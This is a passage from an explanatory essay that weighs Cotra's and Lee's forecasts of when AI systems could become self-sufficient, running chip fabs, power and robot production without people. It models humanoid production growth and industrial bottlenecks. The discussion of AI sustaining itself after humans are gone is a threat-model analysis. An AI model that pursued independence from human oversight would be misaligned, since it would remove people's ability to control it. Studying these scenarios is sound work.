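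Her other reply is that an AI could learn the work quickly by experiment, but the slow pace of a fab would limit its experiments however fast the AI thinks. If a wafer takes three months to finish, an engineer who needs to see the finished chip before choosing the next experiment can run only four in a row each year. The AI could run many experiments side by side and test some steps separately, which would help a lot. It would also have the enormous amount of data that a modern fab's machines record.

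Training AI on the job still looks like the more realistic of the two routes, though it would probably take several years and require the cooperation of the people who run the fabs.

### The forecasts by Cotra and Lee

In early 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In their debate, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years.

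They agree about the present, since both guess that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. Lee thinks a society in which an AI gave all the orders through earpieces would need about as many people to sustain it.

Much of the disagreement is about how far greater intelligence would speed up physical work. Cotra explains her reasoning in a later post in Planned Obsolescence, using three milestones for any industry. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce something, however little, without people. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow but would sit idle without people.

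Cotra expects AI research to pass all three milestones before AI production does, meaning the whole chain of chips, fabs and power. She thinks AI systems might be adequate at research within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mines and fabs. After that, she thinks, automating production would mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

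Lee expects this last stage to be slow even with perfect software, just as delivery robots and driverless taxis have spread slowly. He also thinks the human body may have advantages that are hard to copy in steel and plastic. For example, a cut finger heals, and a person can work for decades with the right food and rest.

Cotra agrees that AI systems might not use robots to maintain and build their hardware. She can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

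A weakness of Cotra's ten-year forecast is that AI wouldn't be self-sufficient until it could do every essential job in the supply chain. If AI could run fabs and power stations by 2036 but people still had to service ASML's machines, the AI population would stop growing when those machines wore out. Lee's forecast has a different weakness, since chipmakers have much more to gain from automation than a lunch delivery company does. His estimate of a less than 10% chance within twenty years looks too confident for a field that has changed so much in the past five, but Cotra's date requires success in a great many areas at once.

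### How fast robots could multiply

During the debate, Cotra asked Lee what he would say if factories were already making robots that everyone considered as good as human bodies, and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that growth is very predictable once mass production gets going. If factories make A robots in the first year and multiply their output by g each year, they will have made A × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1) robots after n years.

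If 10,000 robots are built in the first year and output doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in the 14th year. That is the lower of Lee's two figures for robots "all over the place". If output quadruples every year instead, the total passes 100 million in the 8th year.

Production has already passed that starting point. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that about 19,100 humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 for the same period. TechNode also cites forecasts of 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which imply growth of about 70% a year.

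| First-year output | Yearly growth in output | When the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles | 14th year |
| 10,000 | Quadruples | 8th year |
| 60,000 (2026 forecast) | Rises by 70% | 14th year (2039) |
| 60,000 (2026 forecast) | Doubles | 11th year (2036) |
| 60,000 (2026 forecast) | Quadruples | 7th year (2032) |

Starting with six times as many robots saves about three years if output doubles annually, and only about one if it quadruples. The growth rate matters much more, and it is hard to predict. Humanoid shipments have nearly quadrupled in the past year, but in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) think this pace is probably anomalous, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Consistent with this, Counterpoint Research reports that more than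 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and recording training data, 13% to factories and 5% to warehouses.

The calculation leaves out repair, materials and skill. Repair matters less while production is growing fast. Suppose every robot wears out after one year. With output doubling each year from 60,000, the number of working robots would still pass 100 million in the 12th year, only a year later than if none wore out, because about half of all the robots ever made would be less than a year old. Once growth stopped, factories would have to make 100 million robots a year just to keep the number steady.

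Denain and Rivière compared the parts a humanoid needs with world production of each. Most are plentiful. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used any. The doubling scenario passes that level in 2030. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to be making at least four times as many by then, so a gear shortage probably wouldn't stop the doubling.

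The quadrupling scenario, which reaches about 15 million humanoids a year in 2030, is much less likely. Denain and Rivière considered what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful that demand soared at the end of 2027. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable three years later, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably have simple hands.

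The most serious omission is skill. A hundred million of today's humanoids couldn't run a chip factory, and Denain and Rivière assume that robots have become able to do most manual work. If robots don't reach that point until 2040, a large stock built earlier would help only if better software could make their old hardware useful.

To become self-sufficient, AI systems would have to expand mines, steelworks and power stations as well as robot production. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast they could do this, using American government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. If robots and computers did all the work, growth would depend on how fast factories and machines could produce more of themselves. The essay estimates that the economy could then double in about 1.2 years with wartime-style shifts, or in nine months if every machine ran continuously. These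 estimates allow for the cost of the robots, poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays.

The economy would first have to shift toward machinery, which would grow from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction, which would grow from 5% to 20%. By the essay's estimate, this transition would take several years. The method also uses averages for whole industries, so it can't account for a fab sitting idle because it lacks one chemical. And because it assumes full automation from the start, it estimates how fast a self-sufficient economy could grow once it existed and doesn't help settle whether Cotra or Lee is right about the date.

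Some links might grow much faster than the average. Epoch AI describes a minimal solar power system that Damon Binder designed for an economy with abundant robot labour, and that could double in weeks. Electricity would be an urgent problem on the day people disappeared, but if this is right, it might not remain one, and chipmaking would be a more likely bottleneck.

People would have to start the process in any case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that industrial growth will eventually be rapid but will start fairly gradually, because humans would have to help build the first capable robots. By Denain and Rivière's figures, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.
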